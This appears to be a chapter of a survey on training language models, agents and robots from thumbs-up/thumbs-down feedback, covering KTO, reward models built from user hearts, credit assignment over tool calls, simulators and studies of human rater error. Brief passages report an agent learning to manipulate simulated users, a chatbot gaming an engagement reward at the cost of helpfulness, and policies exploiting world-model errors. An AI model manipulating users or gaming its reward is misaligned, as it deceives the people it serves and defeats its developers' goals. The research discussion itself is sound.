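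KTO was tested on datasets of paired preferences, with each pair split into a liked and a disliked answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The KTO model still did better than the DPO model when 90 per cent of the liked answers were discarded and λ_D was raised to 13.33. On a set of school mathematics problems, which a program can mark, KTO scored 53.5 per cent and DPO scored 40. Fixing the reference point at 0 lowered KTO's score by 4 points.

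People judged only one of the comparisons. They chose between a model's answer and an existing answer from the dataset, 214 times for each method, and preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9 per cent of the time and the DPO model's 62.1 per cent. When GPT-4 was the judge on the same kind of test, the figures were 65.2 and 60.0 per cent, and the difference was not significant. The human result is encouraging, but none of the training labels were thumbs up or down that people gave in ordinary use. Users who give a thumbs up or down usually haven't seen an alternative answer, unlike people comparing two.

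### A classifier inside the policy

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the policy itself as a classifier that predicts whether an answer gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The reward r is β times the log-ratio, and the predicted probability of a thumbs up is σ(r − δ), where δ is an adjustable shift. Training uses the ordinary logistic regression loss, which is −log σ(r − δ) for a liked answer and −log σ(δ − r) for a disliked one.

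They prove that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's. If a is the liked answer's reward minus δ and b is δ minus the disliked answer's reward, then

DPO loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ)

classifier loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ + e⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ)

Reducing the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though training doesn't need paired answers. The gap between the two losses comes from e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ, which is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average rewards of liked and disliked answers.

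A further correction accounts for differences between the prompts behind liked and disliked answers. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs up concern writing and most thumbs down concern code. Jung and colleagues train a small model to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that the answer to a prompt got a thumbs up. They then multiply the loss on each disliked answer by P(up) / P(down), so that the disliked answers count as if they came from the same mix of prompts as the liked ones. A disliked answer to a prompt with an 80 per cent chance of a thumbs up has a weight of 4, and one with a 20 per cent chance has a weight of 0.25.

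In a test with a small model and GPT-4 as the judge, the plain classifier's answers beat those of GPT-3.5 12.2 per cent of the time, and using both corrections raised this to 16.2 per cent. The thumbs came from existing helpfulness scores, with the top score counted as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down.

The evidence is mixed on which loss is better. On two of the three datasets that Jung and colleagues built in this way, KTO did not improve the small model at all. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one like the classifier's, the score on the mathematics problems fell by 11 points. The labels that the model fits worst have the most influence on training under the logarithmic loss, but almost none under KTO. KTO therefore seems the better choice when many ratings are careless, and the corrected classifier when praise and complaints come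 from different kinds of requests.

### A reward model built from hearts

The designer can instead train a classifier on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use it as a reward model. This takes more computation, but the reward model can score answers nobody has seen, so the policy's training can continue without new feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues did this at Meta with live reactions to the company's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

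Users could leave a heart on a message, and did so on about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more strongly linked to whether a new user was still active in the second week. They collected a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10 per cent, and trained a model to predict the heart from the message and up to ten earlier turns. A message without a heart was labelled 0, although most of these users had probably never thought of reacting.

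The team then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters on this reward and on rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the best score. The team trained three versions, with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 with the moderate weight (9.7 per cent) and 1,280 with the high one (28 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7 to 19 per cent, and it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person can send many. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one is much less likely to be.

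However, average helpfulness, which another reward model scored, fell by 4 per cent with the moderate weight and 16 per cent with the high one. The high-weight version also said "bye" about four times as often as the baseline, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

The heart predictor was more convincing as a test before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company could use it to reject a version that people would probably like less, without training the chatbot to maximise the score.

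Another Meta team gave such predictors a smaller role in training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to predict thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. They used only the thumbs-up and reply classifiers, and only to help select training examples. Trained annotators' comparisons provided the main reward, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

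### Converse, label, update, repeat

Each thumbs up or thumbs down rates an answer the model gave before it was updated. The update changes how the model answers, so the old labels may not cover its new mistakes. Developers therefore train in rounds. In each round, the current model holds conversations, people or programs label them, and KTO or another method uses the labels to update the model.

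Williams and colleagues ran this loop entirely in simulation. One language model wrote thousands of opening situations, such as a customer who wants to book a flight, and other models played the user and rated the replies. Conversations with very high ratings counted as thumbs up, and those with very low ratings as thumbs down. The team trained the agent with KTO after each round and continued until the average rating stopped rising. The agent's behaviour changed markedly within a few rounds, partly for the worse, because it learned to manipulate the simulated users.

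The conversations had only one or two turns. In exploratory tests with up to ten, training became so unstable that the longer conversations brought no clear change. Iterated KTO is a simple way to improve single replies, but there is little evidence that it can train an agent over a long task.

Nie and colleagues repeated a similar loop with people over 15 versions of Meta's chatbot characters. They tested eight versions on randomly chosen users after the public launch, and seven increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth of use and 19.4 per cent in depth. These gains reflect the whole process, of which thumbs were a small part.

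Each round takes time, so it matters whether training needs fresh answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) report in *Humanline* that training on fresh answers generally works better than training on stored ones. But when they modified KTO and similar methods to select or weight data in a way that mimics how people perceive probabilities, training on stored data matched training on fresh answers and ran up to six times faster. A developer might therefore need fewer rounds, although stored labels can't reveal a fault that only the newest model has.

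### One thumb for many tool calls

An agent that books a trip may ask the customer questions, search for flights, call a booking tool and retry after an error before it gets a single thumbs up or thumbs down. KTO can treat everything the agent wrote in a run as one long answer, and *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) adapts KTO's loss to runs with several tool calls. The single judgement then applies to the run's good and bad steps alike, as in the corridor example.

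*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes how large this problem has become. Agents' runs now take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-repair test they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Much recent work on the problem starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run i gets the advantage

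Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where Rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight runs succeed, every token in the successful runs has an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the others −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing. In the experiments below, programs checked whether a run had succeeded. They therefore show how to divide a one-bit verdict among many actions, but leave open how well the methods would cope with people's mistakes. A user also normally sees one run, whereas GRPO needs a verdict on each of several.

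*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a failure of a version of GRPO that computes the mean and standard deviation over turns, so that longer runs count for more. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell. The agent still called its tools about as often, but fewer and fewer of those calls succeeded.

For example, three runs might each succeed in two turns with one 50-token tool call, while a fourth fails after six turns and five such calls. Half of the twelve turns belong to successful runs, so the advantage is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Tool-call tokens contribute 150 from the successful runs and −250 from the failed run, so training discourages tool calls on balance, although three of the four runs succeeded. This imbalance is common in practice because agents tend to call a tool again after an error, which adds calls to failed runs.

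The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token so that their average is no longer negative. In the example the average is −0.25, so the advantages become 1.25 and −0.75, and calls in successful runs still have higher advantages than calls in failed ones. The method also compares runs with and without tools on the same prompt and has the model practise tool calls from earlier successful runs. Average accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems rose by 4.6 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 3 billion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent.

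### Clues from along the way

Other methods use feedback on individual steps. *Step-KTO* (2025) combines yes-or-no judgements of each step in a mathematical solution with one of the final answer, and applies a KTO-style loss to both. A person or an automated system has to supply the step judgements.

The conversation itself may contain the missing judgements. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use a simulated customer's next reply as feedback on what the agent has done since the customer's previous message. A reply scores +1 if it confirms something or supplies information the agent requested, −1 if it challenges a proposal or asks for clarification, and 0 if it is vague. They compare this score with those of other runs at the same point, multiply the result by 0.5 and add it to the advantage from the final outcome.

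The team trained agents on airline and retail tasks and tested them on nine sets of customer-service tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, agents trained with the feedback had an average success rate of 40.6 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for agents that learned only from the outcome. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52.7 and 42.5 per cent. Each figure is an average over three training runs. In a further test with the smaller model, shifting the feedback by one reply or assigning its signs at random removed the gain.

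Most of the improvement came from two sets of telecom tasks. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. The simulator supplied a hidden label with each reply, such as "confirm" or "challenge". Real customers don't provide these labels, so the method would need software to infer them from the customers' words, and errors in that software could reduce the gain.

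*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the environment's replies instead. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You open" counts in its favour. Several unproductive steps in a row also count against the latest one. The software multiplies each step's reward by a weight based on these signals. If a failed run has a total reward of 0, the weights change nothing, so the method mainly separates useful from useless steps in successful runs.

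A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 95.3 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.9 per cent with GRPO. On WebShop its success rate was 75.9 per cent, higher than GRPO's 71.4 per cent but lower than the 78.7 per cent for GraphGPO, another step-by-step method. Huo and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier publications, so differences in training conditions may explain some of the gaps.

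All these methods rely on guesses about which steps mattered, and Zhang proves that a record of a run's text, actions and outcomes can be insufficient even to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server jams in half of an agent's runs, the agent happens to restart it in exactly those runs, and the record doesn't show the jam. Every run succeeds. The records would be identical whether restarting rescued the jammed runs or was unnecessary there and would have ruined the others. To find out, a developer has to restore the exact situation before the action, including anything hidden from the agent, try an alternative and compare the outcomes.

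## What training in a simulator makes possible

One advantage of training on yes-or-no feedback in a simulator is that developers can restore an exact situation as often as they like, which is rarely possible outside software. In some simulators, programmers write the rules, such as the physics of a robot arm. Others are *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what follows an action. A language model can also simulate the environment.

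### Failures that harm no one

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, give the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, counted such failures in a three-dimensional computer game where an agent collects apples on a platform without walls. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which gained a point for each apple and lost one for each fall, learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it did.

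A trainer can't prevent a real robot's first accident by saying no, because the feedback normally comes after the action. In a simulator, the accident causes no physical damage, and the agent still learns to avoid it from the trainer's "no".

### Restarting and replaying

A developer can start a simulated episode anywhere. This helps when the corridor trainer approves only of the direct route, since an agent that always starts in cell 1 gets mostly noes. If the first episode starts in cell 4, one answer identifies the correct action there, because a no to stepping left means that stepping right is correct. The next episode starts in cell 3, and so on back to cell 1, so four answers are enough for the whole corridor. A corridor with 20 choices would need 20 answers, whereas trying the policies one by one from the first cell would take about half a million on average. To choose the starting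 points, the developer must know where the goal is.

Replays also help explain failures. When an agent in the apple game stopped short of an apple, Rahtz and colleagues could load that moment into a world model, steer by keyboard and watch how the predicted reward changed. They could also inspect the routes the agent had considered and rejected. In one case, the agent turned away from a visible apple even though it had considered a route that led there. The fault lay in the reward model, which had not responded to the apple.

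Large simulators restart episodes automatically. The robot simulator described in *Isaac Lab* (2025) runs thousands of copies of a task at once and resets each copy when its episode ends. But Christiano and colleagues found that automatic endings can reveal part of the task. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent may learn to stay upright without any feedback about falling, for example because a fall cuts off later approval. The researchers removed such endings from their tests so that the agent had to learn the task from feedback alone.

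### One judgement for thousands of steps

Simulators run so fast that a person can judge only a tiny part of an agent's behaviour in them. For example, a trainer who gives one judgement every three seconds gives 1,200 an hour. In that hour, a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second produces 3.6 million steps, or 3,000 for each judgement. If each judgement covers a clip of 30 steps, the trainer sees 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour.

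Current simulators can be much faster. With eight graphics processors, *Isaac Lab* reached more than 1.6 million steps a second while an agent learned to open a drawer with a robot arm. At that speed, the simulator would run 4.8 million steps for each judgement, and the same trainer would see about one step in 160,000.

A learned reward model has to score nearly all of the agent's behaviour, because human feedback is slow and expensive. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with the environment. Even in 2017, five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, while the computing to train an agent on an Atari game cost about $25.

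The reward model is reliable only for behaviour that resembles what people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. People therefore have to keep answering questions as the agent changes, though less often. The team halved the rate of questions each time the number of steps doubled.

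### Choosing the clips and staging the hazards

Because a person sees so little of what the agent does, the choice of clips matters a great deal. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They then generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, randomly chosen pairs worked better. The method also chooses only from what the agent has already done, so a hazard the agent has never encountered can't appear in a clip.

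Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removed that limit with a method called ReQueST, which invents behaviour for a person to judge. A world model first learns from recordings of the environment. The software then searches for a short run τ that makes this sum as large as possible:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful the person's answer is likely to be, p is the probability of the run under the world model, and λ sets how realistic the run has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first favours runs on which several reward models disagree. The second favours runs with a high predicted reward, so that the person can correct the reward model if it overrates bad behaviour. The third favours runs with a low predicted reward, to produce runs that contain hazards. The fourth favours runs unlike any that the person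 has seen.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward for a step is then

R = p(good) × R_good + p(neutral) × R_neutral + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe

where the probabilities come from the reward model and the designer sets the three values. With values of 1, 0 and −10, a step that is 70 per cent likely to be good and 10 per cent likely to be unsafe has a reward of −0.3, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. The third label separates disastrous steps from merely useless ones, which a plain no can't do.

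After training, the agent uses the world model to plan. It compares the predicted rewards of different action sequences, begins the one with the highest, and soon plans again.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, far from the trap, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in the way. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from positions they had reached in training entered it in 75 per cent of runs. Because the team designed this task so that ordinary exploration would rarely find the trap, the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks.

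The best value of λ also varied by task. The trap task required λ = 0, which let the software place the agent in positions it would not have reached on its own. In a car racing game, the most realistic runs worked best. Reddy and colleagues point out that a person may find unrealistic behaviour hard to interpret.

### ReQueST with human trainers

Rahtz and colleagues used people for both exploration and feedback. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the apple game while trying not to fall, and a world model learned from the recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 clips from the world model. The first 500 showed random behaviour, and the other 200 showed behaviour with especially high or low predicted reward.

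The contractor labelled each clip by drawing a curve over it with the mouse, high when the agent was close to an apple and at its minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. This gave a value between −1 and 1 for each moment instead of a yes-or-no label.

Over all of training, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on platform size. The falls under ReQueST were all mistakes contractors made during the recordings. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent and one for random movement. The result is encouraging, although the "real" environment was itself a game.

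The team also tried the good, neutral and unsafe labels of the original method, and that agent could barely eat one apple consistently. "Good" applied only to the moment of eating, and only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had hardly any examples of success. A trainer who said yes to each step toward an apple would have provided many more positive examples, but the team did not test this. The comparison with the version that used curves is less clear because that version also had a hand-written bonus for eating apples.

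ReQueST also makes the person wait while the software searches for each new set of clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues instead let a person drive a car inside a world model for a few minutes, including off the road and into obstacles. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and gives a reason for each choice. A preference counts as 1 if the reason is that the other clip is unsafe, while an ordinary preference counts as 0.75. In tests with real users, generating clips this way took much less computing than other methods. The safety reasons could make the finished agent safer, but sometimes made it perform worse.

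### Approving a robot's next move

A person can also judge behaviour in advance without a world model. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) describe SEED, which gives a robot arm a few ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at a given point or pushing in a given direction. The agent proposes a skill and a place to use it. A red dot and a line on a camera image show the proposal, and the person rates it good or bad. The arm moves only if the rating is good. If the agent proposes to pick up a broom at a point too far from the handle, the person can reject the proposal, and the agent learns from the rejection without the arm attempting the grasp.

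As in TAMER, the agent learns to predict the person's answers. Most of its early proposals are bad, so it trains on equal numbers of good and bad ones where it can. Each yes-or-no answer covers a whole skill, which typically takes about 100 small movements.

Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on three real tasks and compared it with MAPLE-aff, which uses the same kind of skills but learns from programmed rewards and carries out every choice. They counted a safety violation each time someone had to press the emergency stop or reset the scene by hand.

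| Task | Violations per decision, MAPLE-aff | Violations per decision, SEED |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep a toy into a dustpan | 8.50% | 1.11% |
| Put a toy in a drawer and close it | 1.19% | 0.40% |
| Cook a sausage and put it in a bun | 3.54% | 0.51% |

SEED's violation rates probably count rejected proposals as decisions. If so, the rate per executed skill was higher, although rejecting proposals is how SEED avoids accidents. The original TAMER had rates of 0.25 to 0.49 per cent, but each of its decisions was a single small movement. At 0.25 per cent per movement, the chance of at least one violation in 100 movements is about 22 per cent if the movements are independent. TAMER never completed a task when it received as many answers as SEED.

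SEED learned all three tasks, but each task had only one trainer, who trained the robot twice. The second attempt went much better than the first, which Hiranaka and colleagues attribute to the trainers learning to give better feedback. The camera image shows only where the arm will go, so the trainer has to imagine what the movement will do. Since the arm moved only after approval, the trainer must have approved the actions that led to the remaining violations.

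### When the preview is wrong

A world model predicts what will happen, but its predictions may be wrong. A policy can exploit these errors, for example by passing through a wall in a simulated maze. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out that a person who judges success at the task may prefer this shortcut and so reinforce the error. They propose asking which of two runs is more realistic and using the answers to correct the world model. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent when the questions concentrated on places where the model was uncertain. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so it is still unclear how well people would do.

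Some robot systems generate both a video of the task and the actions to carry it out, and the two may not match. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that the share of generated videos ending in success rose from 18 to 50 per cent during training. When a world model predicted the results of the actions, the share ending in success stayed between 6 and 13 per cent. A person who approved the videos would often have approved actions that were likely to fail.

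Long previews are especially hard to trust. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a world model that predicted five steps at a time. The model could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones only five to ten steps ahead, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Robots that planned entirely from its predictions rarely succeeded.

Rahtz and colleagues had similar trouble with long predictions. Their scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours, so they could not use the world model to check that the finished agent was safe. They also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual game, which a developer could not do with a dangerous machine. For now, previews seem most useful for judging short pieces of behaviour, and they do not replace a final test.

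### Language models that play the environment

An agent that works in offices or online shops needs a simulator of software rather than physics. Building one usually requires programming every tool the agent might call. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the language model o4-mini to simulate the environment. The model's prompt contains the tools' descriptions and reply formats, an example run and everything the agent has done so far. If the agent looks up a customer, o4-mini generates a plausible fictional record.

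At the end of each run, o4-mini also labels the task completed or not completed, with a reward of 1 or 0. A person could in principle give this yes-or-no feedback on the whole episode instead, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on office tasks that used one application, then tested it on tasks that used two or three. After training in an environment simulated by o4-mini, the model completed 64.7 per cent of the two-application tasks and 34.5 per cent of the three-application ones. After training in the real environment, it completed 60.8 and 28.6 per cent. They suggest that the simulated environment gave more helpful error messages. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message, while o4-mini might give a specific reason, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break.

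The percentages imply that each test had only about 50 tasks, so the lead is only two or three tasks. Still, the result suggests that an invented environment can be good enough for practice. Li and colleagues warn that such an environment may differ systematically from the real one, and an agent that learns to rely on helpful explanations may struggle with software that doesn't provide them.

### Simulation first, people later

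Developers often combine these possibilities in stages. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robots that work with people and reports a virtual-reality experiment on when to ask for feedback. The review screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20 publications, including the SEED paper.

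The robot usually starts with pre-training by trial and error in simulation, so that it has a working policy before anyone judges it. It then gets synthetic feedback from software that stands in for a person, which allows far more practice than people could supervise. Finally, real people adapt the policy to their own needs. They may first watch the robot on a screen and later work with a physical robot or in a mock-up of the workplace.

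This order makes sense because it saves people's answers for what the simulator can't provide. However, the review cites only eight of the 20 publications for either of the first two stages, and only one for both. The order therefore describes the field as a whole better than it describes a typical project.

The evidence from the human stage is limited. The review lists ten studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones, and even in the larger ones the participants did not represent the robots' intended users. Most of the studies measured how well the robot did its task, but only one measured whether people felt safe around it.

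## How people give yes-or-no feedback, and what their errors do to the policy

A trainer's answers can be late, rare, too generous or wrong, and each of these faults changes the policy differently. A designer can measure the faults and then decide how far to trust the answers. The designer also directly controls whether the software asks for an answer or waits until the trainer offers one.

### Prompted and volunteered answers

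Coroiu and colleagues compared these two options in virtual reality. Participants stood at a workstation in a simulated factory workshop and sorted objects by colour. A humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. The humanoid stopped automatically when it came within a metre of anyone. A pop-up window asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and participants answered with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

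Of the 48 people who completed the session, four gave no feedback, so the researchers analysed the other 44. For 21 of these, the window appeared with every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe and how much in control they had felt, and how demanding the work had been.

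| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of thumbs up | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs up for each extra unit of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

Prompting people for feedback produced far more answers, with no credible difference in mental workload or in the time spent on each answer. But almost all of the prompted answers were positive. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.6 thumbs down per person with prompts and 1.2 without, even though people gave fewer answers without prompts.

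The volunteered answers also tracked perceived safety much better. The estimated difference between the two groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.13 to 1.9, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

Coroiu and colleagues suggest that volunteered answers were also more sensitive to physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person if it had kept going. Their estimates don't support this. Danger lowered approval slightly more in the prompted group (a difference of 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35) and had almost no effect on the volunteers' answers.

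The researchers point out two weaknesses in their prompts. The prompt window appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. And because the robot always stopped in time, its distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too close. The participants were a convenience sample from the researchers' own institute. They rated how safe they felt only once, at the end, so the study links feeling unsafe overall to a smaller share of thumbs up but doesn't establish that each thumbs down marked an unsafe moment.

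Nobody trained a robot on these answers, so we don't know whether the volunteered or the prompted ones would have produced the better policy. Volunteered answers seem more useful for learning what bothers people, but a robot would learn nothing from people who never volunteer any. A designer could keep a complaint button available at all times and add a few prompts at random moments, away from the end of a task.

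### Judging a move or suggesting one

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate people's answers are. Twenty university students with no machine learning experience trained an agent in Mountain Car after the researchers explained the solution to them. Ten judged the agent's last action with a yes, which added 1 to its reward, or a no, which subtracted 1. The other ten suggested the next action, left or right, and the agent obeyed. Both groups had half a second per step to respond and could choose not to. They continued until they thought the agent had learned the task or they were tired of helping.

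The best policy in Mountain Car is known to be to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could mark every answer as right or wrong. Suggestions were about twice as accurate as judgements, a difference far too large to be chance even with ten people per group (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹). The students who made suggestions also responded at almost twice the rate, but the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues called this second difference significant by using a threshold of 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results.

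They think the judgements were inaccurate mainly because they came too late. The best action in Mountain Car stays the same for many steps in a row, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is usually still right. But a late judgement applies to an action the student never meant to judge. If an untrained agent picks at random among its three actions, a late yes falls on the right one only a third of the time. Suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which fits this explanation.

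If so, the software was more at fault than the students' judgement, because it assigned each answer to the latest step. TAMER's delay distribution is meant to prevent this error. The comparison also favoured suggestions because everyone had just heard the solution. Someone who can recognise good behaviour but not produce it would have nothing to suggest.

Accuracy also depends on how much the trainer sees. Kharyal and colleagues had people rate simulated robots from 200-step clips, because 50-step clips were too short to judge properly.

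### What generosity does to the evidence

In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, an average of 66 per cent of judgements were positive, and every student gave at least 57 per cent praise. This tendency to praise can grow during training. The 2025 paper *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback* notes that trainers in earlier tests of TAMER favoured praise more as the robot improved.

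A trainer who approves too readily can trap an agent in a loop if the agent adds up approval as reward. The effect is milder if the agent treats each answer as evidence about an action, but a no then carries more weight than a yes. Suppose a trainer approves of 95 per cent of right actions and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A yes is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. A no is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so one no outweighs three yeses.

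The Advise formula gives a yes and a no equal weight, so it would lose much of the information in this trainer's noes. An agent could instead estimate two error rates for each trainer, one for judging right actions and one for judging wrong ones. Using both rates would also help the agent make good use of the rare complaints in experiments like Coroiu and colleagues'.

### The same clips twice

Trainers also change their minds. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 90 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered good or bad, and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but the researchers didn't tell the workers. Three robotics experts who tried the test beforehand had not noticed the repetition.

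On average, workers who answered good or bad gave the same answer 76.3 per cent of the time when they judged a clip twice. Those who gave scores repeated the exact score only 25.2 per cent of the time, but 77.7 per cent of their second scores were within two points of the first. Random scores would agree that closely about 40 per cent of the time, and random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. With that two-point allowance, scores are no less consistent than yes-or-no answers. Scoring also took hardly any longer, as both groups needed between 29 and 30 minutes.

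Workers' standards also drifted. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average answer changed noticeably between the two halves, and it rose for 48 of them. In the good-or-bad group, 15 of 45 workers gave significantly different answers in the second half, compared with 27 of 45 in the group that gave scores. Since the clips were the same, the robot's progress can't explain this. Because of this drift, an agent that learns to predict feedback will predict better feedback for situations it reaches late in a session than for equally good ones it reached early.

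Workers were even less consistent with each other than with themselves. The average worker's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other workers in the good-or-bad group and 84 per cent in the scoring group. An agent that treats feedback from several people as if it came from one person will therefore mistake differences between people for differences between actions.

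### Turning scores into weighted yeses and noes

Yu and colleagues then tried to keep the extra detail in the scores while removing some of the noise. Their method, STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), assumes that each person has one range of scores for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they don't. It splits a person's first 20 scores at the average into a positive and a negative group. Each later score joins whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. The software then treats the score as a yes or a no, giving it more weight the further it is from the opposite group. A 6 can therefore count as a strong yes from a harsh judge and a no from a generous one.

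The researchers trained one TAMER agent on each worker's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents that learned from scores with STEADY earned 4.22 points more on average than agents that learned from good-or-bad answers, and 5.12 more than those that learned from the raw scores. Treating every score above 5 as a yes did about as badly as using the raw scores.

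The raw scores were slightly worse than yes-or-no answers, by 0.9 points, so the advantage came from the correction. The result comes from one easy task that rewarded every step toward the button, and the researchers developed STEADY with data from the same task. A designer has a reason to collect scores if they can be calibrated for each person, but yes-or-no answers are safer without that correction.

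### Tired trainers and busy trainers

Long sessions wear people out, especially when the questions are repetitive. Bignold and colleagues cite experiments by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz in which some teachers said a constant stream of questions made them "turn their brain off". *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) measured the burden of different ways to collect preferences about an assistive robot. Participants comparing pairs of options completed about 41 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and reported severe fatigue. Describing their wishes in their own words took them just over six minutes. Giving a yes or no about a single clip is probably less tiring than making a comparison, but it is just as repetitive.

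People's motivation to teach also fades. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) reports an experiment in which software gave some people feedback based on the gap between what they intended to teach and what the robot had learned, and gave others feedback on the robot's performance. After the first round of positive feedback, 54 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second continued teaching. By the fifth round, the shares had fallen to 29 and 27 per cent.

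A trainer who stops giving feedback early leaves the agent without guidance in situations it reaches only once it is competent. Trainers may also stop because they misjudge how much the agent has learned. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that giving feedback affected how accurate people thought a system was, even though the researchers had secretly kept its accuracy constant. A test is therefore a better way to judge whether the agent has learned enough than the trainer's impression.

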